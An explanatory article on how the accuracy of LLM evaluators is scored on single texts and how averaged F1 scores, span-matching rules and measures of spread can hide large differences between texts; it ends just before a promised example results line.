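# Variation between texts in the accuracy of LLM evaluators, and what an averaged F1 score hides

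## How is an LLM evaluator scored on a single text?

An LLM evaluator is a large language model used to find errors in texts or to judge texts against stated criteria. Researchers and companies use evaluators to mark mistranslations, check summaries against their sources and grade other models' answers, largely because expert human readers are slow and expensive. Publishers of an evaluator usually report its accuracy as one figure, averaged over a test set. An evaluator that is moderately accurate on every text can get the same average as one that is perfect on most texts and useless on the rest. The average is calculated from scores on single texts, and scoring even one text involves choices that the final number doesn't show.

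A typical task for an LLM evaluator is to find the statements in a summary that the source text does not support. *Fine-Grained Detection of Context-Grounded Hallucinations Using LLMs* (Peisakhovsky, Gekhman et al., 2025) gives an example about the Apollo 11 mission. In the source, Neil Armstrong is 38 and Buzz Aldrin is 39, and they launch on July 16, 1969 and land four days later. In the summary, both men are 39 and they land on July 16. Given both texts, a good evaluator returns two findings (reported errors), one about Armstrong's age and one about the landing date.

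This is harder than it looks, because a statement can be true and still have no support in the source. If the source mentions only "an asteroid" and the summary correctly names it as Ryugu, the name counts as an error. All four models in the study (large models from 2024) missed this kind of error more often than any other. When annotators replaced such details with false ones, for example London with another British city, the model caught 88% of the replacements. Its background knowledge had apparently interfered with checking the source.

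A user cannot see such misses in the evaluator's output. To find them, someone has to compare that output with gold annotation, the labels that human readers gave the same texts. A vote among several models is a poor substitute. In *Can We Trust This Evaluation?*, Ba, Mancenido and Pan (2026) looked at panels of 5 to 17 models on five benchmarks and found the majority wrong on 19% to 37% of the items. Models with overlapping training data can agree on a wrong answer for the same reason.

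### Hits, false alarms and misses

Suppose human readers have marked 10 errors in a summary, the evaluator reports 8, and 6 of those 8 match a gold error. The 6 matches are true positives (TP). The other 2 findings match nothing in the gold annotation and are false positives (FP), and the 4 gold errors that the evaluator missed are false negatives (FN). Precision is the share of the findings that match the gold annotation, and recall is the share of the gold errors that the evaluator finds:

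precision = TP / (TP + FP) = 6 / 8 = 0.75

recall = TP / (TP + FN) = 6 / 10 = 0.60

F1 is the harmonic mean of the two, a measure that, as Christen, Hand and Kirielle note in their review of it, comes from information retrieval:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN) = 12 / 18 = 0.67

The ordinary mean of 0.75 and 0.60 is 0.675, so the choice of mean hardly matters here, but it matters a lot when precision and recall are far apart. An evaluator that correctly reports one error in this summary and nothing else has a precision of 1.0 and a recall of 0.1. The ordinary mean would be 0.55, while F1 is 0.18. F1 on a single text also changes in large steps. With 10 gold errors and 8 findings, one match more or less changes it by 0.11.

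Most classification problems have a fourth count, true negatives, which are the harmless items the classifier correctly left unflagged. These can't be sensibly counted in running text, because an error can begin and end at any character. A summary of n characters contains n(n + 1)/2 possible spans (stretches of text), or 500,500 for 1,000 characters, and nearly all of them match neither a gold error nor a finding. *From Twisted Facts to Rogue Agents* (Qiu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) leaves the count undefined for spans because its data don't exhaustively mark the correct passages. It does count true negatives for yes-or-no verdicts on whole texts, where the number of items is known in advance.

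Accuracy, the share of all decisions that are right, can't be calculated without true negatives. This is not a great loss, because an evaluator can have high accuracy and still miss most errors. In *LLM Validation Makes Minimal-Pair Benchmarks Easier for Language Models* (2026), a panel of language models had to flag the faulty items in BLiMP, a set of sentence pairs for testing grammar. The panel agreed with human judges on about 95% of the pairs, slightly more than a panel of three humans did (92%), because most pairs are fine and the models flagged very few. But it found only 11% of the faulty pairs, against 46% for the three humans, and its F1 was 0.16 against their 0.33. *Judging the Judges* (Thakur, Choudhary and colleagues, 2024) reported a similar problem with older models, some of which agreed with humans on more than 90% of answers but still gave total scores more than 10 points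 off.

When a text has no gold errors, recall is 0/0, so F1 needs a convention. *Span-Level Machine Translation Meta-Evaluation* (Perrella, Morales Agostinho and Zaragoza, 2026) sets precision to 1 when the evaluator reports nothing and recall to 1 when there are no gold errors. Such a text then gets an F1 of 1 if the evaluator reports nothing and 0 if it reports even one error. Between 19% and 77% of the translations in the paper's test sets had no gold errors, so this case is common.

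### When does a finding match a gold error?

The scoring described above assumes that we can tell which findings match. If the annotators and the evaluator both mark spans, a program can compare the positions, but it needs a rule for what counts as a match. Perrella and colleagues illustrate this with the sentence "The quick brown fox jumps". If the annotators marked "quick brown" and "fox" while the evaluator marked "The quick" and "fox", the two marks on "fox" coincide, but the other two share only the word "quick". The score depends on how much credit the rule gives for that partial overlap.

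| Matching rule | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both boundaries must coincide | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Shared characters, summed over the text | 0.67 | 0.57 | 0.62 |
| Partial credit for each finding | 0.78 | 0.73 | 0.75 |
| Any overlap is a full match | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

*Strategies for Span Labeling with Large Language Models* (2026) scores evaluators by shared characters. Perrella and colleagues object to character sums because a long error then weighs more than a short one, although translation annotators treat each as one error. They tested the other rules by artificially lengthening the evaluators' spans. Under the exact rule, F1 fell almost to zero after a few extra characters, which seems too harsh given how often people disagree about boundaries. Under the any-overlap rule, F1 rose, so an evaluator can gain by marking too much. They settled on partial credit.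 The choice of rule also affects rankings. Of the 13 evaluators they ranked on pooled counts, the one in first place under exact matching was seventh under any overlap.

Another option is to set a threshold for overlap. *JuICE* (2026), a benchmark of cultural errors, counts a finding as a match if the words it shares with the gold error make up more than 20% of all the words in the two spans together. For example, "The quick" matches "quick brown" because they share one word of three. The rule agreed best with a language model's verdicts on whether two spans point to the same error at this threshold, though agreement was far from complete (the average F1 between rule and model was 0.79).

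An error has no unique boundary, and no rule of this kind changes that. Belikova and Rykov (2026), in *Mycelium*, scored the same prediction against annotations by character, word, entity and sentence, each with its usual metric, and got results from 0.27 to 1.00. If a summary wrongly mentions a "record number of sales", one annotator might mark the whole phrase and another only "record", and some errors are not confined to one continuous stretch of text. For these reasons, Peisakhovsky and colleagues stopped using spans. Their annotators and evaluators instead describe each error in a sentence, and a second language model (GPT-4o) aligns the two lists.

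One example is a summary about clashes at a gold mine in the north of Peru. The reference annotation lists three details that the source does not support: that the mine is in Peru, that it is in the north, and that it is a gold mine. The evaluator reports the last two, and also reports that the summary omits a police officer's death. The second model matches the two details to the annotation but leaves the omission unmatched, because an omission is not an unsupported statement. This gives 2 true positives, 1 false positive (the omission) and 1 false negative (Peru), so precision, recall and F1 are all 0.67.

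The matching model can also be wrong. Peisakhovsky and colleagues had people do the same matching by hand on 140 development examples, for the outputs of all four evaluators. People also made 95% of the model's matches (its precision), and the model made 92% of the matches that people made (its recall). Over a large test set, wrong matches and missed matches partly cancel, so the total number of matches is only about 3% too low (0.92 / 0.95 = 0.97). But on a single text, a mistake may have nothing to offset it. If the model misses one of the 6 matches in the summary with 10 gold errors, F1 drops from 0.67 to 0.56.

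A scoring method also has to specify how to count repeated findings. When an evaluator reports the same error twice, Peisakhovsky and colleagues count one hit, and the repeat lowers precision. Qiu and colleagues accept every finding that matches some gold error, so a repeat doesn't lower precision. If 2 of the 6 matching findings in the worked summary were repeats, precision would be 0.50 under the first method and 0.75 under the second, with recall at 0.40 under both.

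How much does the matcher matter on real data? On the same model outputs, Qiu and colleagues got an average span F1 of 44.4 (out of 100) with an overlap rule and 36.8 with a language model as matcher. The two sets of scores correlated at 0.97, so on that benchmark it was mainly the level that moved. Popov, Bokhyan and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Prompts*, saw a language-model matcher push scores the other way. One of their translation evaluators, running on a Claude model, had an F1 of 47.3 with any overlap, 36.8 with partial credit and 54.1 with GPT-5.4 as the matcher. A professional linguist, scored against colleagues in the same way, reached 45.5, about 40 and 53.1. Whether this evaluator beats the expert therefore depends on the rule. (Their strongest evaluator, which merges the output of three models, was ahead with any overlap, at 52.1, and with the language-model matcher, at 56.4.)

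Even with perfect matching, an evaluator that finds a real error that annotators missed gets a false positive for it. Peisakhovsky and colleagues had a model propose further errors in their summaries and had people filter the proposals, which raised the number of gold errors from 1,627 to 2,131. Of 500 summaries previously labelled as free of errors, 128 turned out to contain errors. In *Averaging Bias*, Zhang, Feng and Zhou (2026) also found real errors in summaries that human annotators had judged faithful. If 1 of the 2 false positives in the worked summary is a real error that annotators missed, the correct counts are 7 true positives, 1 false positive and 4 false negatives, and F1 is 0.74 instead of 0.67.

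### Two evaluators with the same average

In a hypothetical test, evaluators A and B each report 10 findings on each of ten texts. Every text has 10 gold errors, the gold annotation is complete, and the matching of findings to gold errors is faultless. Evaluator A gets 7 findings right on every text. Evaluator B gets all 10 right on seven texts and none right on the other three.

| | F1 on each of texts 1–7 | F1 on each of texts 8–10 | Gold errors found in all | Average F1 |
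|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluator A | 0.7 | 0.7 | 70 of 100 | 0.7 |
| Evaluator B | 1.0 | 0 | 70 of 100 | 0.7 |

Each evaluator makes 100 findings, of which 70 are right. Both score 0.7 on every usual average, whether one averages the scores of the ten texts or adds up the counts first. On less tidy data, these two methods can give different results.

An editor who sends a summary back because of an evaluator's report is relying on that one report, not on the evaluator's average score. With evaluator A, the editor can plan for three false alarms and three misses each time. Evaluator B's reports are either flawless or worthless, and its F1 of 0.7 doesn't help the editor tell which kind they have.

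## Why can the same results give different averaged F1 scores?

Evaluators A and B scored 0.7 by every method of averaging because each of their texts had 10 gold errors and 10 findings. Real texts differ in both counts, so the average depends on which of the three common formulas is used. Below, n is the number of texts and Σ is the sum over all of them.

Pooled F1 is a single score, computed from the counts of all texts added together:

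pooled F1 = 2ΣTP / (2ΣTP + ΣFP + ΣFN)

Mean per-text F1 is the ordinary average of the scores on single texts:

mean per-text F1 = ΣF1 / n

F1 of averages is the harmonic mean of average precision and average recall:

F1 of averages = 2 × (ΣP / n) × (ΣR / n) / (ΣP / n + ΣR / n)

The denominator of pooled F1 is the number of findings plus the number of gold errors in the whole test set. Pooled F1 is therefore an average of the per-text F1 scores, weighted by each text's number of findings plus gold errors. Mean per-text F1 gives every text the same weight. F1 of averages also gives every text the same weight in average precision and average recall, but it doesn't depend on which precision and recall came from the same text.

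Suppose an evaluator checks a long report with 40 gold errors and makes 40 findings, of which 36 are right. It then checks four short notes with 2 gold errors each, and makes 2 findings per note, of which 1 is right. Its F1 is 0.9 on the report and 0.5 on each note.

pooled F1 = 2 × 40 / (48 + 48) = 0.83

mean per-text F1 = (0.9 + 4 × 0.5) / 5 = 0.58

The report accounts for 80 of the 96 findings and gold errors, or five sixths of the pooled weight. A pooled F1 of 0.83 would lead someone who mostly checks short notes to expect far too much from the evaluator. Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer (2026) similarly warn in *Model validation in machine learning* that a strong pooled score on medical data can hide a hospital or a group of patients on which the model does badly.

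A text's weight in pooled F1 also depends on how many findings the evaluator reports, so a text with many false alarms pulls pooled F1 down more than its share of the gold errors would suggest. *Apples-to-Apples in Cross-Validation Studies* (Forman and Scholz, 2010) gives a real example with groups of documents in place of texts. A classifier had to pick out 15 documents from 1,504, which were split into four groups. In one group it raised 13 false alarms, and its F1 there was 38%. That group has 44% of the weight in pooled F1 but 25% in the mean of the four scores. Pooled F1 was 58%, the mean was 69%, and F1 of averages was 73%.

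Forman and Scholz also tested which formula comes closest to the true F1. They simulated a classifier with a true F1 of 80% a million times, each time dividing 1,000 cases into ten groups. Pooled F1 was almost exactly right on average. When 5% of the cases were positive, F1 of averages was more than 1% too high and the mean of the group scores was slightly too low.

Mean per-text F1 is too low because missing one more error lowers a text's F1 by more than finding one more raises it. An evaluator that never raises a false alarm and finds each error with a probability of one half has a pooled F1 of 0.67 over many texts. If every text has 2 gold errors, the evaluator finds neither in a quarter of the texts (F1 of 0), one in half of them (0.67) and both in the remaining quarter (1), so its mean F1 is 0.58. With 20 gold errors per text, the mean would be 0.66. Short texts therefore lower mean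 per-text F1 even when the evaluator is just as good on them.

I would be careful about applying the simulation to texts, though.

Forman and Scholz split one data set at random, so all ten groups share a single true F1. But an evaluator may really be better on some texts than on others. In that case, pooled F1 and mean per-text F1 estimate different quantities, and the simulation doesn't show which one a user needs.

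### Averaging precision and recall first

An F1 score calculated from average precision and average recall can be far higher than the F1 score on any single text. Suppose text X has 10 gold errors and the evaluator reports only 2, both correctly. Text Y has 2 gold errors, and the evaluator finds both but makes 10 findings in all. Each text has an F1 of about 0.33, but average precision and average recall are both 0.6, which gives an F1 of 0.6.

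| | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text X | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.33 |
| Text Y | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.33 |
| Average | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.33 |

The evaluator's F1 is 0.33 on each text, and its pooled F1 is also 0.33. But its average precision and average recall are both 0.6, so its F1 of averages is 0.60. The high precision on X makes up for the low precision on Y in the average, but someone reading the report on Y still has to deal with 8 false alarms.

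*Macro F1 and Macro F1* (Opitz and Burst, 2019) proves that F1 of averages is never below the mean of the separate F1 scores, and that the gap can get arbitrarily close to 0.5. The paper is about averaging over the classes a classifier sorts items into, each with its own precision and recall, rather than over texts. In one example with two classes, each class has an F1 of 0.02, but F1 of averages is 0.50. In another, a change to the classifier's errors raises F1 of averages from 0.50 to 0.55 but lowers the mean F1 from 0.49 to 0.48, so which version scores higher depends on the formula.

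The inequality also holds for texts. Opitz and Burst derive it from an identity for the gap between the two scores. With P and R for the precision and recall on texts i and j, it reads:

gap = [1 / (n × Σ(P + R))] × the sum over all i and j of (PᵢRⱼ − PⱼRᵢ)² / ((Pᵢ + Rᵢ)(Pⱼ + Rⱼ))

To get there, they put both scores over a common denominator and group the terms by pairs, so that each group forms a square. The algebra works for any n pairs of numbers, whether each pair describes a class or a text. For X and Y, the square is (1 × 1 − 0.2 × 0.2)² = 0.92. Dividing by 1.2 × 1.2 gives 0.64, which counts twice (X with Y and Y with X), for a total of 1.28. Dividing that by 2 × 2.4 gives 0.27, the difference between 0.60 and 0.33.

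The gap can't be negative because a square can't be negative. It is zero only if PᵢRⱼ = PⱼRᵢ for every pair, so that the ratio of precision to recall is the same in every text. Texts with no matches have a precision and recall of 0, so they add nothing to the sum.

One part of the theorem does not carry over from classes to texts. Opitz and Burst show that, for classes, the two scores are equal exactly when precision equals recall in every class. Their proof needs a confusion matrix, the table of true against predicted classes, in which a false positive for one class is always a false negative for another. But a false positive in one text is not a false negative in another. An evaluator with a precision of 0.5 and a recall of 1 on every text therefore gets the same score from both methods, even though its precision and recall differ.

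The choice of formula can also reverse a ranking of evaluators. A steadier evaluator might make as many findings as there are gold errors and get half of them right, 5 of 10 on X and 1 of 2 on Y. It would score 0.50 by all three formulas. It would beat the erratic evaluator by mean per-text F1 and pooled F1, 0.50 to 0.33, but lose by F1 of averages, 0.50 to 0.60. Opitz and Burst recommend the mean of the F1 scores and ask researchers to at least state which formula they use.

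### What do "micro" and "macro" mean?

Most papers call their averages "micro F1" and "macro F1". Micro usually means pooled, but macro is ambiguous. *A Closer Look at Classification Evaluation Metrics* (Opitz, 2024) lists papers that use "macro F1" for the mean of F1 scores and others that use it for the F1 of averages. It also reports that authors often justify a macro score by saying that their data are imbalanced, without explaining how they expect the score to help. Opitz, like much of the literature, uses macro for an average over classes, but in work on LLM evaluators it may be an average over texts.

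A "micro" F1 is not always calculated from pooled counts. In *LLMs as Assessors*, Saha, Mitra and Dutta (2026) asked language models to highlight the passages of Wikipedia articles that answer a query, and compared the result with human highlighting. Their micro average is taken over all pairs of a query and an article, while their macro average is taken within each query first and then over queries. For one setup with Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, they report a micro precision of 0.5634, a recall of 0.6681 and an F1 of 0.6113. That F1 is the harmonic mean of the other two figures, so it was calculated from average precision and average recall rather than from pooled counts.

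Readers can use the inequality to check published figures. In another setup with the same model, Saha and colleagues report a macro precision of 0.3684, a recall of 0.6912 and an F1 of 0.5312. The harmonic mean of the first two is 0.48. A mean of F1 scores can't exceed this if all three figures cover the same queries with the same weights, so either the queries or weights differ, or one of the figures is wrong. Baygin and colleagues say a validation report must state the aggregation rule, and more detail about that rule would help here.

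### What is F1 when a text has no errors or no findings?

Like recall on a text without gold errors, precision is undefined (0/0) when the evaluator reports nothing. F1 computed from the counts is 0/0 only when both happen at once. Six texts are enough to show how much depends on the treatment of these cases:

| | Gold errors | Findings | Matches | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
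| Texts 1 and 2, each | 5 | 5 | 4 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Texts 3 and 4, each | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0/0 | 0/0 | 0/0 |
| Text 5 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0/0 | 0 |
| Text 6 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0/0 | 0 | 0 |

| Treatment | Mean per-text F1 |
|---|---|
| Count an F1 of 0/0 as 1 | 0.60 |
| Count an F1 of 0/0 as 0 | 0.27 |
| Skip texts 3 and 4 | 0.40 |
| Skip every text with an undefined precision or recall | 0.80 |
| Report texts with and without gold errors separately | 0.53 with; 2 of 3 correctly left unmarked without |

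Pooled F1 is 0.67 under any of the first three treatments, because texts 3 and 4 add nothing to the counts. For the same reason, correctly leaving a text alone does not raise an evaluator's pooled F1.

Counting 0/0 as 0 is hard to defend for error-free texts. The evaluator correctly reported no errors in texts 3 and 4, but it gets the same score for them as for its false alarm on text 5.

Counting F1 as 1 when a text has no gold errors and the evaluator reports none is more sensible, but it rewards evaluators for reporting nothing. Perrella and colleagues use this convention, and 77% of the translations in their test set contained no gold errors. On such a set, an evaluator that never reports an error would have a mean per-text F1 of 0.77 and a pooled F1 of 0. Popov and colleagues chose pooled scores partly because averaging by segment can overstate the quality of an evaluator with low recall.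 Perrella and colleagues also recommend pooling. In their ranking with partial credit for overlaps, an evaluator based on Qwen3 235B came first on pooled counts but tenth when they averaged by translation. False alarms on error-free translations may well be the reason.

On an error-free text, the first false alarm lowers F1 to 0, and further false alarms don't change it. *Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding for Error Span Detection* (2025) describes this as a defect of F1 on single texts, because marking one harmless character gets the same 0 as marking a long passage if neither overlaps a gold error.

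Skipping texts can be worse still, because it can remove a complete failure from the average. In a second example from Forman and Scholz, the classifier found none of the 4 documents it should have found in one of four groups, and reported nothing else there. The mean F1 was 67% when this group was scored as 0 and 89% when it was left out, while pooled F1 was 77%.

The same thing can happen with LLM evaluators. In *Reviewing Scientific Papers for Critical Problems With Reasoning LLMs*, Zhang and Abernethy (2025) gave five models 245 papers that their authors had withdrawn because of serious errors. Each model could report up to five problems per paper, and two language models judged whether the problems were real. The average precision for each model left out papers on which it reported nothing. Claude 3.7 Sonnet reported nothing on 64.9% of the papers and had the highest average precision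 of the five, 36.4%, compared with 29.5% for OpenAI's o3. But the judges confirmed only 149 of Claude's findings, compared with 350 of o3's, and Claude identified the error behind the withdrawal in 11% of papers, compared with 48% for o3.

If the skipped papers counted as 0, Claude's average precision would be about 13%. If they counted as 1, it would be about 78%, which is absurd when every paper in the set has a known error. Pooling doesn't solve this either, because precision ignores misses however one averages it. Zhang and Abernethy judged o3 the best of the five at finding problems.

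Separate scores avoid having to choose a value for 0/0. The organisers of WMT (2026), an annual conference on machine translation, have made detecting error-free segments a separate task. *An LLM-enabled semantic-centric framework to consume privacy policies* (Zhao, Melnychuk and colleagues, 2025) reports F1 separately for segments (single lines of a policy) with and without something to find. One task was to mark the words that describe what a company does with personal data. OpenAI's o1 and a version of GPT-4o that Zhao and colleagues had fine-tuned both had an overall F1 of 0.82 on this task. On the segments that contained such words, the fine-tuned model scored 0.60 and o1 scored 0.00, so nearly all of o1's overall score came from segments where the right answer was to mark nothing.

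## How is the spread between texts measured and reported?

Splitting a test set into texts with and without errors, as Zhao and colleagues did, still leaves one average for each group. A measure of spread describes how much the scores differ from text to text. The common measures give these results for evaluators A and B, which both average 0.7 over ten texts:

| Measure of per-text F1 | Evaluator A | Evaluator B |
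|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation | 0 | 0.48 |
| Range | 0.7 to 0.7 | 0 to 1 |
| Lower quartile, median, upper quartile | 0.7, 0.7, 0.7 | 0, 1, 1 |
| Average over the worst tenth of texts | 0.7 | 0 |
| Share of texts with F1 below 0.5 | 0% | 30% |

The standard deviation comes from the squared distances between the scores and their mean:

standard deviation = √(Σ(F1 − mean)² / (n − 1))

Seven of B's scores are 0.3 above the mean and three are 0.7 below it. The squares of these differences add up to 7 × 0.09 + 3 × 0.49 = 2.1, so the standard deviation is √(2.1 / 9) = 0.48. (Some programs divide by n instead of n − 1, which gives 0.46.) B's scores are all 0 or 1, so its standard deviation is the highest possible for ten scores between 0 and 1 with a mean of 0.7. With a mean of 0.9, the maximum is 0.32, so comparing the standard deviations of evaluators with very different averages is risky.

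*Are Neural Ranking Models Robust?* (2021), a paper on search engines, divides each query's score by the mean score before taking the variance, to remove the influence of the mean. I doubt this would work for F1. An evaluator that scores 1 on nine of ten texts and 0 on the tenth has the same standard deviation as one that scores 1 on one text and 0 on the other nine. After the division, their variances are 0.11 and 9, so the result still depends heavily on the mean.

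The other measures also have weaknesses. The range depends on only two texts and can only widen as texts are added. When there are few texts, quartiles depend on how the software calculates them. B's lower quartile is 0 if calculated as the median of its five lowest scores, but a common interpolation rule gives 0.25, which B did not score on any text. The worst tenth of ten texts is a single text, so B would get the same 0 if it had failed on only one text.

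The share of texts below a threshold is probably the easiest figure for a user to act on, but it depends on the threshold. With a threshold of 0.8 instead of 0.5, the share is 100% for A and still 30% for B. A sensible threshold is the F1 below which an editor would rather check the text without the evaluator, and researchers should choose it before they see the scores.

Noisy scores are more spread out than the true values behind them, so part of any measured spread is due to chance. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Reliability* shows this for benchmark scores.

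### One standard deviation can fit very different scores

Evaluators C, D and E all have an average F1 of 0.7 and a standard deviation of 0.21 on ten texts:

| | Scores | Below 0.5 | Below 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluator C | 0.5 on five texts, 0.9 on five | 0% | 50% |
| Evaluator D | 0.3 on two texts, 0.8 on eight | 20% | 20% |
| Evaluator E | 0.1 on one text, 0.77 on nine | 10% | 10% |

Neither the average nor the standard deviation distinguishes Evaluator C from Evaluator E. Evaluator C is mediocre on half of the texts but never fails badly. Evaluator E is fairly steady but fails almost completely on one text, which its developer would want to look at first.

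With ten or even fifty texts, a dot plot can show every score as one dot on a scale from 0 to 1, so there is little reason to summarise them. A boxplot is less informative here. It draws a box from the lower to the upper quartile and marks the median, so B's box would stretch from 0 to 1 without showing that no text scored in between. With hundreds of texts, a histogram is easier to read than a dot plot and still shows such gaps.

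### Precision and recall need separate spreads

Texts X and Y had the same F1, although the evaluator reported too little on one and too much on the other. When this happens throughout a test set, the spread of F1 doesn't show it. Suppose each of ten texts has 10 gold errors. On each of five texts, evaluator F reports 5 errors, all correctly. On each of the other five, it reports 20 errors, including all 10 gold errors.

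| | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Texts 1–5 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.67 |
| Texts 6–10 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.67 |
| Standard deviation over all ten | 0.26 | 0.26 | 0 |

The standard deviation of F1 is 0, but an editor has to search for 5 missed errors in each of the first five texts and throw out 10 false alarms in each of the others.

The separate standard deviations don't show whether precision and recall rise and fall together across texts. An evaluator with a precision and recall of 1.0 on five texts and 0.5 on the other five would have the same standard deviations as F, 0.26 for both. A scatter plot with recall on the horizontal axis, precision on the vertical axis and one point per text would distinguish the two evaluators. F's points lie in the top left and bottom right, which suggests that it reports too much on some texts and too little on others, a problem that a different prompt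 might fix. The other evaluator's points lie along the rising diagonal, which suggests that some texts are harder than others.

### What does "plus or minus" mean in a results table?

The standard error of an average is the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of texts. For B, it is 0.48 / √10 = 0.15. The standard error measures the uncertainty of the average, so it shrinks as texts are added. If B were tested on 1,000 texts and still failed on 30% of them, its standard deviation would be 0.46, almost the same as before, but its standard error would be about 0.01.

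Either the standard deviation or the standard error can follow "±" in a table. A reader who takes the 0.15 in "0.70 ± 0.15" for the standard deviation will expect most texts to score between 0.55 and 0.85, but B has no text in that range. If the reader instead takes the 0.48 in "0.70 ± 0.48" for the standard error, they will think that the test results give almost no information about B's average. The number after "±" may also be half the width of a confidence interval.

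In papers on language models, the sign can also refer to repeated runs on the same texts. Kulkarni and Vaideeswaran (2026), in *ListQA*, asked 34 models 9,045 questions that call for a list, such as the songs by Bruno Mars that were nominated for a certain award. A language model judged each item in the answers, which gave an F1 for every question. When the judge scored all of Claude Opus 4.6's answers five times, the average F1 stayed between 0.3465 and 0.3473. "0.347 ± 0.0004" would be a fair summary of those runs, but 39% of the answers had an F1 of 0, and the rest averaged 0.57. (These are the scores of the model that answered, not of the judge, but the same can happen when an LLM evaluator is the one being scored.)

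A few words in the caption, such as "standard deviation between texts", prevent all of these misreadings.

### How search researchers dealt with failed topics

Researchers in information retrieval had a similar problem more than twenty years ago, because a search engine that does well on one topic can fail on the next. The US standards agency NIST runs an annual series of workshops, the Text REtrieval Conference (TREC), in which participants' systems search the same documents on the same topics, such as how young children are protected against lead poisoning from paint and water pipes (a 2004 topic). A system's average precision on a topic is calculated by taking the precision after each relevant document in its ranked list and averaging over all relevant documents, with 0 for those it didn't find. The mean over topics is called MAP (mean average precision). It gives every topic the same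 weight, just as mean per-text F1 does with texts. Voorhees (2004) explains in *Overview of TREC 2004* that the field weights topics equally because it treats all users as equally important.

TREC started its Robust Track in 2003 to improve results on the worst topics. "Users remember abject failures," Voorhees wrote, adding that a few such failures can make people give up on a system, though they barely lower its average over topics. The first year's results were strong evidence that tuning systems for a higher average mostly helped topics that were already going well, and sometimes made the poor ones worse. A developer who chooses prompts for an LLM evaluator by average F1 could easily get the same result.

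The Robust Track's first measures for topics on which systems did poorly were unstable, because a topic on which a system finds almost nothing gives very little information. In 2004 the organisers used 250 topics and added the geometric mean of the topic scores, which Voorhees judged more stable than the earlier measures for the same number of topics. In 2005 there were only 50 topics, and NIST's *TREC 2005 Robust Track Guidelines* (2005) dropped two of the older measures and made the geometric mean the official one.

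To get a geometric mean, one multiplies the n scores and takes the nth root, or equivalently averages their logarithms:

geometric mean = exp(Σ ln(F1) / n)

The geometric mean works with ratios, so a rise from 0.05 to 0.1 counts as much as a rise from 0.25 to 0.5, as *Cheap IR Evaluation* (2020) points out. The lowest scores therefore affect it strongly. Evaluators C, D and E have the same average and standard deviation, but their geometric means are 0.67, 0.66 and 0.63, which puts them in the same order as their scores on their worst texts.

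Evaluator A's geometric mean is 0.7, the same as its ordinary mean. Evaluator B's is 0, because a single 0 makes the whole product 0. An evaluator that is wrong on all ten texts would get the same score as B, which is perfect on seven. The usual remedy is a floor, a small value that replaces every 0, but the result then depends on the floor:

| Floor | Geometric mean of evaluator B |
|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.25 |
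| 0.001 | 0.13 |
| 0.00001 | 0.03 |

An evaluator with an F1 of 0.2 on every text has a geometric mean of 0.2. It ranks below B if B's zeros are replaced with a floor of 0.01, but above B if the floor is 0.001, so the ranking depends on an arbitrary choice. F1 on a short text is often exactly 0. Zeros are probably less of a problem in search, where a system can return 1,000 documents per topic and will usually find at least one relevant document.

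*Score Aggregation Techniques in Retrieval Experimentation* (Ravana and Moffat, 2009) compared several kinds of average on past TREC results. When many topic scores were close to 0, an adjusted geometric mean ranked systems more consistently than the ordinary mean. Standardising the scores had the same benefit, and more consistently.

The geometric mean is more useful alongside the ordinary mean than as a replacement for it. The two are equal only if all scores are equal, so a large gap between them is a sign of spread. NIST's *Robust track results* list both for each system. In 2005, a system from Queens College in New York had a MAP of 0.2303 and a geometric mean of 0.1252, while one from Johns Hopkins University had 0.1528 and 0.0607. The second system had two thirds of the first one's MAP but less than half of its geometric mean. Each results sheet also plots how far the system was from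 the median on every topic and how its MAP rises as the worst topics are left out. A similar sheet would work well for an LLM evaluator.

The geometric mean can be far lower than the arithmetic mean. BioASQ's *Oracle*, a results page for a biomedical question-answering challenge, lists a system with a mean average precision (MAP) of 0.0892 and a geometric mean of 0.0005. A geometric mean that low requires many topics with scores at or near 0, although its value also depends on the floor used to keep a single score of 0 from making the whole mean 0.

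### What do recent papers report?

Some recent papers report much more than an average, but the spread they report is not always the spread between texts. In *Two Truths and A Lie?*, Shefa, Salado and colleagues (2026) had ten models from OpenAI and Anthropic check engineering requirements, which are short statements of what a system must do. The main test set had 13 requirements for a robotic device on the International Space Station. Each model judged them 100 times against seven quality criteria, and experts supplied the gold annotation. The paper has boxplots of precision, recall and F1, and gives false alarms and misses separately for each criterion. Claude Opus 4.7's F1 had a median of 0.40, a range of 0.17 to 0.57 and a standard deviation of 0.09.

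The results by criterion show differences that the overall F1 doesn't. Claude missed a median of 50% of the gold errors for both "unambiguous" and "complete". But the standard deviation was 0.12 for "unambiguous" and 0.39 for "complete", where the share of missed errors ranged from none to all. For "necessary", Claude missed every gold error in all 100 runs.

That last result is weak evidence about how Claude handles unnecessary requirements in general, because Claude apparently missed the same error 100 times. Its median false-alarm rate for "necessary" was 0.17, which fits 2 false alarms on 12 requirements and leaves only 1 of the 13 with a gold error. By the same arithmetic, "complete" has 2 gold errors.

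All of these distributions come from repeated runs on the same 13 requirements. Shefa and colleagues compare texts only once, using a second set of 20 requirements that students wrote for a book-retrieval device. GPT-5's median F1 was 0.43 on the first set and 0.75 on the second. That difference is nearly four times the standard deviation between GPT-5's runs on the first set (0.085), so repeating the test on one text would have given a poor idea of how much the scores can vary.

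Kulkarni and Vaideeswaran give only averages in their main results table, but an appendix plots every model's scores on individual questions. Most models have many zeros and some scattered partial scores. The strongest models have many scores at both ends of the scale and fewer in the middle, rather like evaluator B.

The paper reports less about its judge, which is also an LLM evaluator. People graded 571 of the same answers, and the paper compares the two sets of grades by their averages (for GPT-5.4's answers, 0.328 from the judge and 0.349 from people), their correlation (0.965 over all answers) and their agreement on single list items (92.8%). It doesn't show how much the judge's grade differed from the human grade on each answer.

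The paper reports that pairs of judges differ by an average of about 0.02 in F1 per answer. The correct lists have only 3 to 10 items, so one changed verdict typically moves F1 by 0.1 or more. Most answers must therefore have received the same score from both judges, while a minority received quite different scores. A histogram of the differences would have shown how large that minority is.

### A results line for evaluator B

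A useful results line states the number of texts and gold errors, says which average it uses and labels every measure of spread. With only ten texts, it can also give all the scores:

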